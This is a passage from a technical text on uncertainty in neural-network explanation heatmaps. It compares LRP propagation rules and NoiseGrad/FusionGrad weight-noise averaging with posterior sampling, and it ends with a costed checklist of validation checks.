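Even a perfectly calibrated interval describes only the uncertainty about the weights. On a single fixed network, changing the propagation rule moved the relevance of $x_1$ from −4 to 1, and posterior sampling under one rule would not reveal that difference. Training data make some networks more probable than others, but they don't make LRP-0 more probable than the gamma rule, because the rules measure different things. It is therefore clearer to show the results for each rule side by side than to pool the heatmaps into one wide interval. The same goes for reference values, such as the baseline of integrated gradients or the pixel limits in the $z^B$-rule.

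The choice of architecture is different, because there is real uncertainty about which model is right. A posterior over the weights of VGG-16 leaves out this uncertainty, since every sample has the same architecture. Suppose a pixel has a mean relevance of 2 across samples of one architecture and 4 across samples of another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. If both architectures count equally, the combined standard deviation is 1.12, more than twice that of either posterior. This comparison requires that the two architectures' logits have similar scales and that the rules treat their layers comparably. Otherwise the difference may not reflect what the models learned.

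Bortolussi and colleagues note that variational inference, which approximates the posterior, often understates uncertainty, and this can make a Bayesian neural network behave much like an ordinary one. They also don't accept the bootstrap, which trains each network on a random resample of the data, as a replacement, because in their view it varies the networks along the data manifold but not at right angles to it.

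### Adding noise to the weights instead

A much cheaper way to get many heatmaps is to disturb the weights of one trained network. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, multiply every weight by its own random factor and average the resulting explanations:

$$W_m = \hat{W} \odot \eta_m, \qquad \eta_m \sim \mathcal{N}(1, \sigma^2 I).$$

NoiseGrad requires no retraining and works with any attribution method, including LRP. The user increases the noise level $\sigma$ until the network has lost about 5% of its accuracy advantage over random guessing. With ten equally common classes and 90% accuracy, this means raising $\sigma$ until accuracy falls to 86%. Bykov and colleagues found that 10 samples were sufficient, and in two example photographs the heatmaps stopped improving at 25. A variant called FusionGrad adds noise to the image as well as the weights.

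The methods were tested on 256 images of digits pasted onto photographs, with absolute gradients as heatmaps. Localisation was measured by relevance rank accuracy, with a box around the digit as the mask. Faithfulness is the correlation between the scores of removed pixels and the resulting drop in the output. Sensitivity is how much the heatmap changes under small random changes to the image, and lower is better.

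| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 |

NoiseGrad cut the sensitivity by about 70% without sampling a real posterior. The test used random changes, which are milder than an attack, but the result supports the suspicion that much of the stability of Bayesian heatmaps comes from averaging. Faithfulness, or how well the heatmaps reflect what the network uses, rose only slightly, from 0.341 to 0.364.

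Bykov and colleagues describe the noise as a crude approximation to a posterior deliberately widened so that some of the disturbed networks nearly change their decision. In a regression problem with one input, the uncertainty from the noise looked similar to that from HMC and two Laplace approximations, though it was less precise. They chose settings for the noise and the Laplace methods that gave about the same test loss. The comparison therefore gives some evidence of where the uncertainty is high, but not of whether its overall size is right.

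The spread of NoiseGrad's heatmaps should not serve as an uncertainty interval for the relevance scores. NoiseGrad multiplies each weight by random noise $\eta_i$ with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. In a linear model, the relevance $w_i x_i$ therefore becomes $w_i x_i \eta_i$, and its standard deviation is $\sigma$ times its size. With $\sigma = 0.2$, every 90% interval extends 33% on either side of the score, regardless of how many examples the model was trained on. Such an interval would almost never include zero, even when the data do not determine the sign of the weight. A posterior would show that the sign is uncertain. NoiseGrad is a reasonable way to get a steadier heatmap, but it cannot replace a posterior for judging how well the data determine a score.

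### A checklist with costs

The checks below run roughly from cheap to expensive. The costs assume 100 posterior samples and one photograph unless stated otherwise.

| Check | How to do it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Report the explained output, propagation rules, sampling method, dropout rate or equivalent, number of samples and percentiles | None |
| Cheap alternative | Compare the mean heatmap with the NoiseGrad average | 25 heatmaps, no training |
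| Sampling error | Draw a second set of samples and compare the percentiles | 100 heatmaps |
| Propagation rule | Explain the same samples with another reasonable rule | 100 backward passes |
| Stability | Add random noise, then attack the averaged prediction with 40 steps and 10 networks per step | 400 forward and backward passes, plus 200 heatmaps |
| Faithfulness | Remove 100 patches in order of relevance and average the outputs of all networks each time | 10,000 forward passes |
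| Other solutions | Train five networks from new random starts and see whether their scores lie within the intervals | 5 training runs |
| Calibration | Measure coverage on simulated data with known relevances | About 200 training runs of a small network |

The second set of samples takes only a few seconds, even for VGG-16, so there is little reason to omit it. Repeating the stability test on 500 images would take 200,000 forward and backward passes for the attacks alone, which is practical for a published study but not for every new image. The training runs are needed only once per model or sampling method.

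The necessary checks depend on how the heatmaps will be used. Someone who only wants a cleaner picture of where the evidence is needs no further checks if NoiseGrad gives the same result as the posterior. Claiming that a pixel has positive relevance "in 95% of networks" requires at least the second set of samples and the separately trained networks. Calling the range between two percentiles a 90% interval for the true relevance also requires the coverage test.
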